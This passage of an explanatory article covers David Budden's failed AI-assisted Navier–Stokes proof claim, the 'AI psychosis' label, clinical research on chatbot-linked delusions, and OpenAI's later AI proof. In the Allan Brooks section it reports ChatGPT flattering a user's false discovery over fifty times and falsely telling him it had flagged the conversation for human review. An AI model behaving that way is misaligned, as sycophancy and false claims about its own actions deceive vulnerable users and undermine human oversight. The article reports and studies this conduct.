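The deadline was more useful than the money. Most people who claim to have solved a famous problem can keep promising a final version indefinitely, and their critics have to find the error or give up. Budden had named a date, so when he wrote on 5 January that he still meant to finish, even readers who didn't know Lean could see that he was late.

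### Chow's million-dollar bet

On 2 January, Chow suggested that somebody offer to bet Budden $1 million that he was wrong, a hundred times the existing stakes, though he conceded that this "might be questionable ethically". Lean would be used to check whether the proof was valid, and an independent third party would settle the bet. Chow hoped that the bet would also push Lean's users to apply the standards they had been discussing for computer-checked proofs of famous open problems.

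The next day, Chow told Jason Rute that the publicity around a Millennium problem might help to bring such standards about, and that if Budden lost a million, the money could pay for the work. In return, Budden would get publicity and help with Lean. If Budden was willing to raise the stakes and serious about paying when he lost, Chow thought he could find someone to place the other side's money in escrow, where a neutral party would hold it until the result was known. He imagined the Clay Mathematics Institute as the judge.

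With a 2% chance of winning at even money, Budden would have had an expected loss of $960,000. Chow did not say what he found ethically questionable, but an obvious objection is that the plan would have funded a project from the near-certain loss of one man who may have misjudged his own work. As he read more, Chow also increasingly doubted that Budden had a million dollars to spare. Nobody in the thread took up the proposal.

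Letting Lean decide would also have been hard, because both sides would first have had to agree on a formal statement of the problem. Under a contract based on LeanDojo's statement, in which Skrivan and Olšák found a flaw within two hours of Chow's first message, Budden would have lost even if his mathematics was right. If a flaw had instead made the statement too easy to prove, he might have won a million dollars with a five-line trick. Leaving the decision to Clay would have avoided both risks but brought back the wait of at least two years.

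As far as their terms are known, Budden's bets relied on public promises to pay, which a loser could break and keep his money. Escrow would have dealt with that weakness, but a bet can still end in a dispute when the money is held in advance. In 1870 the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace bet £500 against John Hampden, who believed that the Earth was flat, and showed the curve of the surface along a straight stretch of canal. The referee, who was holding the stakes, paid Wallace. Hampden accused Wallace of cheating, harassed him for years, and got his own stake back through the courts.

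## Whether this was "AI psychosis"

The claim that Budden had "AI psychosis" comes mainly from one AI commentator, Nate B. Jones. There is no report that a clinician assessed Budden, and his public behavior has more ordinary explanations.

### Who applied the label

Jones recorded his episode in late December 2025, before Budden's deadline passed. He called Budden perhaps the most prominent recent example of "LLM-induced psychosis", and in the episode's description he promised to show the "specific symptoms" in the Navier–Stokes claim.

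One of these symptoms was Budden's habit of asking chatbots to confirm his work, and the other was refusing to listen to expert peers. According to Learning Library's transcript, Jones considered it psychosis to insist that "me and AI are right" when nearly everyone in the field disagrees. But Jones gave no example of Budden saying anything like this, and Budden did accept coaching from Elliot Glazer, one of his critics.

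Neither symptom is strong evidence of mental illness, since many healthy people want to hear that they are right and many argue with experts. Jones knew roughly a dozen people who were "not in full LLM induced psychosis" but could no longer tell their own expertise from ChatGPT's. His evidence about Budden fits that milder description at least as well as it fits psychosis.

Jones also said that the mathematicians who had looked at Budden's work were all convinced he was suffering from LLM-induced psychosis. Freeman's thread does not support this. Tomas Skrivan thought Budden sounded "like any other crank", Mirek Olšák reported the common belief that he wanted attention for his startup, and Kevin Buzzard called the affair a farce. Nobody used the word "psychosis", though Matthew Coke came closest with a general remark that people who attempt a Millennium problem can get lost or "fall for delusions".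 The comments on *Outcome of David Budden's Navier-Stokes Lean proof claim* are about axioms and definitions.

Some mathematicians may have used the label on X, but Jones named none. Even if they did, their expertise was in judging the proof, not its author's mental health.

It is unclear whether Budden ever responded to the label. The closest he came was a post on 5 January in which he said his battle was with Mathlib, not chatbots, though he may not have had Jones in mind.

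### What psychosis and delusion mean

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality. It is a state rather than a single disease, and it can occur in schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, after taking drugs, or after severe sleep loss. People with psychosis may hear or see things that are not there, speak or think incoherently, or have delusions.

A delusion is, roughly, a false belief that a person holds with great conviction, that others of the same background do not share, and that persists despite clear contrary evidence. The last condition matters most here. Someone can believe a wrong proof for ten years without being deluded if a convincing counterexample would change their mind. Psychiatrists also use the term *overvalued idea* for a belief that is out of proportion to the evidence and takes up much of a person's life, but that the person can still doubt.

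The popular label is much looser. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses "AI psychosis" for cases where long chatbot conversations make someone highly confident in an outlandish belief. Budden may well meet that definition, which does not require him to be ill. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) distinguishes the popular label from "AI-associated psychosis", meaning psychotic symptoms that begin or worsen during heavy chatbot use, and proposes a third, broader term that also covers milder effects. People would disagree much less about Budden if they said which of these they meant.

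### What clinicians have seen

The clinical cases are more severe than anything reported about Budden. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness, who began using ChatGPT heavily for his master's thesis. Over eight weeks he came to believe that he belonged to an international resistance movement, and that he had found a way to predict the stock market and this would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. He wrote to politicians, became increasingly erratic and agreed to enter a psychiatric ward, where staff gave him sedatives against his will. Seven months after leaving, he had no symptoms and a full-time job.

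Like Budden, this man believed he had made an important discovery with a chatbot's help. But he also had a severe manic episode, and his beliefs included a secret movement and a personal mission. Nobody has reported anything similar about Budden.

The size of the chatbot's role varies in other case reports. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no previous psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose mania was clearly caused by drugs. The chatbot appeared to back up his delusions and contradicted medical advice.

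A case report can show that a chatbot reinforced a delusion, but not that the patient would have stayed well without the chatbot. Østergaard concludes that chatbots can lead to severe delusions, but bipolar disorder often first appears in a person's twenties, with or without a chatbot. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist who co-wrote the report on the 26-year-old, is more cautious. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, he compares heavy chatbot use to the many showers one of his patients takes when a manic episode is starting, which are an early sign of the mania and don't cause it. Sarma also thinks a chatbot might make an episode worse or bring it on sooner. He thinks one is unlikely to trigger psychosis in somebody with no underlying vulnerability, but says nobody knows for sure.

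Most proposed mechanisms involve both the user and the chatbot. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a user's vulnerabilities and habits interact with the chatbot's sycophancy and its tendency to make things up. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation for the Observer newspaper, describes a common path that the neuropsychiatrist Tom Pollak and his colleagues identified. Users start with practical questions, come to trust the chatbot, move on to personal or philosophical subjects, and end up in a loop where the chatbot keeps validating what they say.

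### How a sound reasoner can be misled

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* presents a mathematical model in which users are ideal Bayesians, meaning that they adjust their confidence exactly as probability theory requires. Sycophantic chatbots can still lead these users to false conclusions. Forcing the chatbot to state only facts makes this rarer but does not prevent it.

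A simple invented example shows why true statements can mislead. Suppose a user thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that an idea for a proof is right. If the idea is right, 60% of the relevant facts are encouraging. If it is wrong, 40% are. An encouraging fact chosen at random should therefore multiply the odds by

$$\frac{0.6}{0.4} = 1.5.$$

Now suppose that the chatbot mentions only encouraging facts, all of them true, and the user assumes they were selected at random. The odds that the idea is right start at 1 to 99. Twelve such facts multiply the odds by $1.5^{12} \approx 130$, which raises the user's estimate to 57%, and 20 facts raise it to 97%. The user calculates correctly at every step but doesn't account for the discouraging facts the chatbot left out. A user who knew about the omission would learn nothing from the encouraging facts and stay at 1%, and one who only half suspected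 it would end up somewhere in between.

So even extreme confidence in a false proof does not show that somebody's reasoning has broken down. This makes it harder to infer that Budden was ill from the fact that he was sure and wrong.

### How common it is

The best hospital figures come from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, reported in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Researchers searched the records of 215,712 patients who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 patients, about 1 in 7,700, whose psychosis was linked with chatbot use. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no sign of having used a chatbot.

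Of the 28 patients with linked chatbot use, 61% were in their first episode of psychosis. Among all 28, the chatbot had worsened existing symptoms in 64% and was the subject of the delusion in 21%. It rarely triggered new symptoms. These findings support Sarma's view more than Østergaard's, although the study covered a single medical center and used a clinically unvalidated rating system.

The researchers also noted that 24 of the 28 cases appeared after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for its sycophancy. That was about 57% of the study period, so an even spread would have put about 16 cases in it. But many more people were using chatbots by then, which could explain the increase without any change in the models.

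The true number could be higher. The preprint *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* searched for keywords such as "ChatGPT", so it would have missed patients whose doctors never asked about chatbots. The Observer's investigation describes a British man whose doctors took months to connect his psychosis with the chatbot Grok. People who recover without treatment do not appear in hospital records.

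OpenAI's own estimate is far larger. In October 2025 the company said that 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users, or 0.07%, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate doesn't separate people whom ChatGPT made ill from those who are unwell for other reasons. A service with 800 million users will have many of the latter, since about 3% of Americans have psychosis at some point in their lives. OpenAI has not disclosed how it detects the signs. An article from Santa Clara University quotes Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, warning that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that make them look good.

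Doctors' impressions differ too. The Vanderbilt team looked into the question because they had noticed more patients with delusions about AI. The psychiatrist John Torous said in a Harvard (2026) article that he had expected a wave of such patients after reading the news, but it never came. The Human Line Project, a support group, had collected 376 cases by April 2026, but these were self-reported.

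These figures don't show how likely a person in Budden's position is to be psychotic. Estimating that would require knowing how often people who announce a false proof with a chatbot's help turn out to be ill, which nobody has measured. Wrong proofs of famous problems were common long before chatbots. A prize for proving Fermat's Last Theorem drew 621 attempts in the first year after it opened in 1908.

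### Allan Brooks

The best-documented case of a chatbot persuading someone that he had made a mathematical discovery is Allan Brooks, a small-business owner and father from Toronto with no history of mental illness. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that ChatGPT convinced Brooks that he had found a formula with limitless potential, that the world's technological infrastructure was in imminent danger, and that everything depended on what he did next.

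The conversation lasted about three weeks in May 2025 and ran to more than a million words and 300 hours, or about 14 hours a day. Brooks repeatedly asked whether the discovery was real, and once asked whether ChatGPT was just hyping him up. Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, most of them psychiatrists, report that ChatGPT reassured him more than fifty times. Google's Gemini helped him stop believing in the discovery, and he was left shaken and worried that he had an undiagnosed disorder.

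Adler obtained the whole transcript, which *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* describes as longer than all seven Harry Potter books combined. He found that after Brooks realised what was happening, ChatGPT told him it had flagged the conversation to OpenAI for human review, which it had not done and could not do. ChatGPT was so insistent that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, wrote to the company to check.

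Adler also concluded that OpenAI already had software that could detect ChatGPT validating Brooks too much, but had not set up any response to its warnings. Brooks wrote to the company's support staff several times about the harm to him and received mostly generic replies, including advice on personalisation settings. OpenAI said that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

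His case resembles Budden's in outline, but the details differ.

| | Allan Brooks | David Budden |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Small-business owner | Former DeepMind director with a PhD in computer vision and AI |
| Claim | A new formula on which the fate of the world depended | A proof of a well-known, precisely stated problem |
| Chatbot | An earlier version of ChatGPT | Reportedly GPT-5.2, perhaps with others |
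| Time | About three weeks and 300 hours | At least 16 days, hours unknown |
| Available evidence | The full transcript | Public posts, some prompts, two Lean files and a screenshot |
| Outside checks | Gemini | Lean, Glazer and critics on X |
| Reported distress | Paranoia and fear | Anger at Lean |
| How it ended | He realised the discovery was false | On 5 January he still meant to finish |

The most important difference is what each man believed. Brooks's formula came with a story about himself and a threatened world, a pattern psychiatrists would recognise. Budden believed that a solution to a mathematical problem was within reach and that chatbots could help him find it. That was premature in December 2025 but not absurd, since an AI system settled the prize problem nine months later.

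Brooks responded better to outside checks, though. He had doubts, sought another opinion and accepted it, whereas Budden had better checks available and kept going after he failed them. This difference is better evidence that Budden was deluded than his prompts are. But the comparison is imperfect, because Brooks was giving up a belief that he had already made a discovery, while Budden may only have been refusing to abandon an unfinished project.

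The choice of chatbot also matters. In a study reported by the Observer, doctoral researcher Luke Nicholls tested five models with a simulated user who became steadily more delusional. GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro consistently validated the delusions. GPT-5.2, the model Budden reportedly used, was consistently safe, and became safer as the conversation grew more disturbing.

Other tests are less reassuring about ChatGPT. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* reports that all three versions tested, including GPT-5, often responded inappropriately. *DelusionEval* (2026) gave current chatbots the conversation histories of 18 people who reported delusional spirals and found that the chatbots still behaved in ways typical of such spirals.

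Even if Nicholls is right about GPT-5.2, his result may have little bearing on Budden. A model can learn to detect warning signs such as talk of surveillance, secret missions or death, but a request for help with an energy estimate contains no such signs. A model that is safe with a delusional user could therefore still approve a false lemma.

### Delusion, overconfidence or promotion

Delusion would explain why Budden made such an enormous claim and kept to it after specialists pointed out obvious flaws. It would also explain the bet, since a deluded person would sincerely believe the claim. But it doesn't explain why he let Glazer coach him, or why he presented the file that finally compiled as basic results only. Someone with a fixed belief in a finished proof would more likely have called that file the proof. There are also no reports of the signs a psychiatrist would ask about, such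 as sleeplessness, confused speech, or a sudden change from his usual self.

Ordinary overconfidence explains more than "AI psychosis" does. Budden knew a lot about AI and apparently little about differential equations, so he could get pages of plausible mathematics from a chatbot but not see where the argument failed. People also routinely underestimate how long a project will take. Someone who thought the hard part was over and only typing it into Lean remained might well promise a proof within days, bet on it, learn Lean in a hurry and blame the software when he ran late.

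Overconfidence about mathematics is not enough by itself to explain the first Lean file. Budden offered the file as evidence although it was full of errors, and a former engineering director knows to run code before publishing it. He may have trusted the chatbot that wrote it, or he may have been careless.

A wish to promote his company would explain that file, because a striking post attracts attention whether or not the code works. It also fits the screenshots, the public bet and the use of a famous problem's name. But it doesn't explain the work he did afterwards. He shared a file privately with Glazer, though he told his followers about it, and spent part of the holidays fixing errors in files that few people would read. A founder who only wanted publicity also had reason to avoid a deadline ten days away, after which it would be publicly clear that his AI-assisted proof had failed. Nobody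 has shown that the claim brought the company customers or investors.

These explanations can overlap. Most likely, Budden was sincerely overconfident, chatbots made this worse, and he welcomed the attention. This account doesn't assume any motive or illness for which there is no evidence. He may also have had an overvalued idea, which would explain his persistence somewhat better. A delusion is less likely based on the public record, but a few posts and files can't rule one out.

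Budden's complete chat logs would help settle the matter. If he repeatedly refused to consider a specific gap that a chatbot had pointed out, delusion would become more plausible. If he patched each gap and asked again, that would look like overconfidence. If he privately wrote that the proof didn't work while announcing it in public, that would look like promotion.

### Diagnosis from a distance and public warnings

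Since 1973, the American Psychiatric Association has considered it unethical for its members to give psychiatric opinions about public figures without examining them and getting their consent. The rule followed a 1964 survey in the magazine *Fact*, in which 1,189 psychiatrists called the presidential candidate Barry Goldwater psychologically unfit for office. Goldwater sued for libel and won. The rule does not bind a commentator like Jones, but the reason for it applies even more strongly to him, because he has neither examined Budden nor trained in psychiatry.

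A diagnosis like this is also very hard for its subject to answer. On Jones's account, insisting that you are right and the experts are wrong is a symptom, so if Budden had defended himself, Jones could have counted the defence as further evidence. By contrast, a mathematician who says that a file assumes its own conclusion can point to the line, and the author can fix or explain it. Calling the author psychotic adds nothing to that criticism. It may also make backing down more humiliating for him, and it makes the term less useful for people who end up in hospital.

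There is still a good case for a plain public warning. Budden's career shows that technical skill and seniority do not protect people from trusting a chatbot too much, and Brooks's case suggests that a clean medical history does not either. Jones gave sound advice when he told people to ask the chatbot to argue against them, not to mistake its expertise for their own, and to listen when experts disagree. He could have given this advice, using Budden's failed proof as the example, without mentioning psychosis.

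The argument for naming the danger more bluntly is that someone in real trouble may need to hear it, and that friends may dismiss the signs as enthusiasm. 404 Media's *How to Talk to Someone Experiencing 'AI Psychosis'* opens with a man who asked online for a second opinion on a programming project, and a friend who looked and found that none of the code made sense or did anything. The first readers of Budden's Lean file saw something close to this, at least from outside. But the experts in the article advise careful compassion, which is possible for a friend talking in private but not for a podcaster who doesn't know the person.

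Sarma's research group is developing a questionnaire that could help friends and doctors tell the difference. Its questions include whether people are honest with others about their chatbot use, whether it affects their work, whether they have tried to stop and failed, and how often they believe AI over a human expert. Sarma says that none of these is necessarily a problem on its own, but that the combination may be concerning. Budden's posts are relevant only to the question about believing AI over a human expert.

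## The AI proof of September 2026 compared with Budden's claim

On 8 September 2026, less than nine months after Budden's first posts, OpenAI published a proof that settles the prize problem as the official description defines it. An internal AI system produced the 166-page argument, and a complete Lean version came out the same day. The theorem states that for every viscosity, some smooth force, acting in a limited region for a limited time, makes the speed of a fluid that starts at rest grow without bound while its energy stays finite. This establishes statements C and D, which allow a force. Budden had apparently claimed that smooth flows stay smooth without a force, which would be A or B.

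### How a smooth force can cause a blow-up

Any flow that blows up can be made to satisfy the Navier–Stokes equations by putting it into them and defining the force as whatever makes the two sides match. But this force will normally become infinite too, and C requires it to stay smooth.

A much simpler equation shows how a blow-up can happen under a smooth force:

$$\frac{du}{dt} = u^2 + f.$$

Suppose $u$ starts at zero and $f$ always equals 1. The solution is $u = \tan t$, which becomes infinite at $t = \pi/2$. Just before then, $du/dt$ and $u^2$ are very large, but they differ by exactly 1. The force only has to move $u$ away from zero, and the growth then comes from the $u^2$ term.

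OpenAI had to arrange a similar cancellation throughout a three-dimensional fluid. The flow it used is a vortex that spirals inwards and narrows into a column. Whenever the time left before the blow-up falls by a factor of 100, the column's radius shrinks tenfold, and the acceleration and friction in its core each grow about a thousandfold. These large terms balance almost exactly inside the core, but not where it joins the calmer fluid around it, and the force needed to make up the difference there would become infinite.

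The proof fixes this by adding ripples to the surrounding region, each forming a full ring around the core. In one kind of ripple, fluid moving outwards spins slightly faster than its surroundings and fluid moving inwards spins slightly slower. The extra velocities average to zero around the ring, but both movements carry spin outwards, and this transport replaces the infinite force. A tiny outside force starts each ripple, which then grows by drawing energy from the vortex until friction damps it. Further corrections remove the remaining infinities, leaving the smooth force in the theorem.

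### Where the proof came from

Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa developed the strategy of using the force to break the equations, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. *Finite-time blowup of the Euler equation without forcing* (2026) cites their 2023 paper on a blow-up in the frictionless Euler equations. The 2023 force had first derivatives but not necessarily second ones, so it was not smooth. *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing* (2026) describes how they and Fan Zheng later extended the approach to a version of Navier–Stokes with much weaker friction. The force still had limited smoothness, whereas Statement C requires a smooth force and full friction.

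Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, took up this programme using large language models. Scientific American reports that progress was slow for most of a year. On 15 August 2026, Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force.

OpenAI started its own effort on 1 September, after hearing a rumor that two Millennium problems had been solved. It set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones. For Navier–Stokes, it gave A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others, so it did not have to guess whether smoothness was true. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours proving that the Euler equations can blow up with no external force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. The successful group had about 10,000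 agents working at once and finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*.

Buckmaster publicly asked whether OpenAI had chosen this direction because it had heard about his and Alpöge's work, and whether their private material in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had contributed. OpenAI acknowledges that the two obtained the forced Euler result first, and denies that its researchers or agents saw any of their work before it was public. But it cannot rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

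### The prize and the unforced case

The Clay Mathematics Institute has promised updates on its evaluation, which will also cover who deserves credit. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize, but Clay takes no submissions, so it could presumably consider the proof anyway. Because of its two-year wait, Clay cannot award the prize before September 2028.

OpenAI's theorem does not cover a fluid with no outside force, which is what most people mean by "the Navier–Stokes problem", as *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out. The force can, however, be very small in one sense. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (Cao, Chi and Nie, 2026) showed that forces that cause a blow-up exist arbitrarily close to any smooth force, including zero, if closeness is measured in a suitably weak way.

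The scaling rule for the equations shows why. Take OpenAI's flow and make it 100 times smaller and 100 times faster. The force becomes a million times stronger, but it acts on a millionth of the volume and for a ten-thousandth of the time. If the force's size at each moment is the square root of its squared strength added up over space, that size grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{(10^6)^2 \times 10^{-6}} = 1{,}000.$$

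The total force over the shorter time is a tenth of what it was. Repeating the step makes this total arbitrarily small, and the flow still blows up. But if the force is exactly zero, a fluid at rest stays at rest.

A slight adjustment to OpenAI's flow also could not have removed the force. The force is smooth but not *analytic*, meaning that near at least one point, no power series describes it. *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) proves that flows with certain key properties of OpenAI's cannot blow up at the expected point if the force is analytic in space. A force of zero is analytic, so an unforced blow-up had to lack at least one of those properties.

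Alpöge and Buckmaster's proof of November 2026 then showed that an unforced blow-up does happen, so A and B are false.

### The two claims side by side

| | Budden, December 2025 | OpenAI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statement targeted | Apparently A or B (smoothness without a force) | C and D (blow-up with a smooth force) |
| Written proof | Promised, but no paper had appeared by early January | 166 pages, published with the announcement |
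| Complete Lean project | None. He posted two files and a screenshot, and shared another file privately | Yes, in a public repository |
| Who could check it | Readers could check fragments, but there was no complete proof to check | Anyone with the right software could run the Lean proof, and specialists could read the paper |
| Time to expert acceptance | Never accepted. Kevin Buzzard dismissed it on the first day | Clay said within three days that the problem had "apparently been settled", and mathematicians built on the result within the month |

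OpenAI's public repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, specifies the exact version of Lean, gives two commands for building the project, and links to instructions for checking it with Comparator, which tests a proof against a trusted statement. Budden had not said which version of Lean he was using.

Mathematicians' early confidence in the AI proof came largely from the Lean check, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported on the day of the announcement. On 12 September there was still no refereed independent verification, according to *Self-similar swirl between contracting porous walls* (2026). The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the result a milestone but said only that the problem "may finally have been resolved".

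Specialists then started working through the argument. *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) covers the self-similar flow, and *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (November 2026) the ripples that correct it. This work is slower than running Lean, but it explains why the proof works. Many people outside the field were still unsure what had been proved, and *Chris Budd*, a Plus Maths podcast episode from 2 November, aimed to clear up the confusion.

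Lance Fortnow observed on Computational Complexity that mathematicians were now using Lean as a "time-stamp", to claim a theorem before writing it up properly. Budden's plan to announce a result on social media and support it with Lean code was therefore less unusual than it had seemed in December, but the code has to be finished to serve this purpose. Buckmaster and Alpöge believed they also had a blow-up for Navier–Stokes with weakened friction, but held that paper back in September because Lean had not finished checking it. Budden announced his result before his Lean code was finished and was still fixing errors two weeks later.

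### Did this vindicate Budden?

OpenAI proved a different statement from the one Budden had apparently claimed, by a method nobody has connected with his work. If he was claiming smoothness without a force, the September theorem neither proved nor refuted his claim, but the November theorem showed it was false. If he was claiming a blow-up, his answer was right, but he still had no proof, and with only two possible answers he could have been right by chance.

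Budden deserves some credit for predicting that AI could soon solve a Millennium problem, which many people would have called absurd in 2025. But he had promised the solution within days, using chatbots that were already on sale. OpenAI says the model that produced the September proof was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which was itself much newer than GPT-5.2, the model Budden reportedly used. It also ran as thousands of cooperating agents, at a cost few individuals could afford. The proof is therefore little evidence that one person with a chatbot subscription could have done the same nine months earlier.

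The September 2026 proof did not show that Budden's critics had been wrong. They objected that his code did not compile, that it assumed too much, and that the promised file never came. These objections apply whether a person or a chatbot wrote his proof. Mirek Olšák had expected that an AI system able to solve such a problem could also cope with Lean, and he was right.

Tomas Skrivan came closest to objecting to the use of AI itself. In Freeman's thread, he compared Budden to a random person who "just lazily asks LLM" to solve an open problem. He was right about Budden's files, but within four months someone solved an open problem in almost exactly that way.

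### Liam Price and the hearing an outsider deserves

In April 2026, Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, gave GPT-5.4 Pro a problem that Paul Erdős had posed about 60 years earlier. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reports that a single prompt produced a proof. Price didn't know the problem's history or that well-known mathematicians had failed to solve it.

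The problem concerns *primitive sets*, which are sets of whole numbers greater than 1 in which no number divides another. For example, {4, 6, 9} is primitive, but {4, 6, 12} is not, because 4 divides 12. Erdős gave each primitive set $A$ a score,

$$\sum_{n \in A} \frac{1}{n \log n},$$

which is about 0.32 for {4, 6, 9}. He conjectured that the prime numbers have the highest possible score, about 1.64, and Jared Duker Lichtman proved this in 2022. Erdős also conjectured that if a set may contain only large numbers, the highest possible score falls towards exactly 1 as the numbers get larger. Lichtman had tried to prove this too and got stuck. Price's chatbot proved it with a formula that was well known in related areas but that nobody had thought to use here.

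Price had far weaker credentials than Budden, but he had a complete argument. He thought it looked right and sent it to Kevin Barreto, a second-year mathematics student at Cambridge, who saw that it might be important. The two then alerted experts. Lichtman called the raw proof "quite poor" and said it took an expert to work out what it meant. He and Terence Tao have since shortened it.

This doesn't mean that an amateur's AI proof is usually right. Price often tried Erdős problems on ChatGPT, and nobody has published a count of his failures. Tao thought the problem had turned out to be easier than expected, because everyone who worked on it had made the same slight wrong turn at the start. There is no sign that Navier–Stokes was easy in this way.

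After the AI proof of September 2026, experts can no longer safely dismiss a claim because its author is an amateur who used a chatbot. But finding time to check such claims is difficult, because chatbots also make wrong proofs easier to produce. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 claimed solutions is right and that a specialist needs ten hours to judge each one. Finding one correct proof would then take 10,000 hours on average. If better AI raised the share of correct claims to 1 in 100, it would still take 1,000 hours. If each author instead had to supply a complete Lean proof of an agreed statement, and checking it took ten minutes, finding a correct proof would take about 170 hours even if only 1 in 1,000 claims were right.

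Such a requirement is now realistic for the Millennium problems. *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, the current guide to the LeanDojo repository, requires a solution to prove one of its listed statements without `sorry`, using only Lean's three standard axioms. Anyone who meets that standard deserves a careful reading, whatever their background, because the remaining work is mainly to confirm that the statement is right. Anyone with only fragments, including a former DeepMind director, can reasonably be asked to finish first.

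Less famous problems often have no agreed statement in Lean, so an outsider may still need an expert willing to read the proof. Price set a good example by showing a complete proof to someone who knew more mathematics than he did and could tell whether it was worth a specialist's time.
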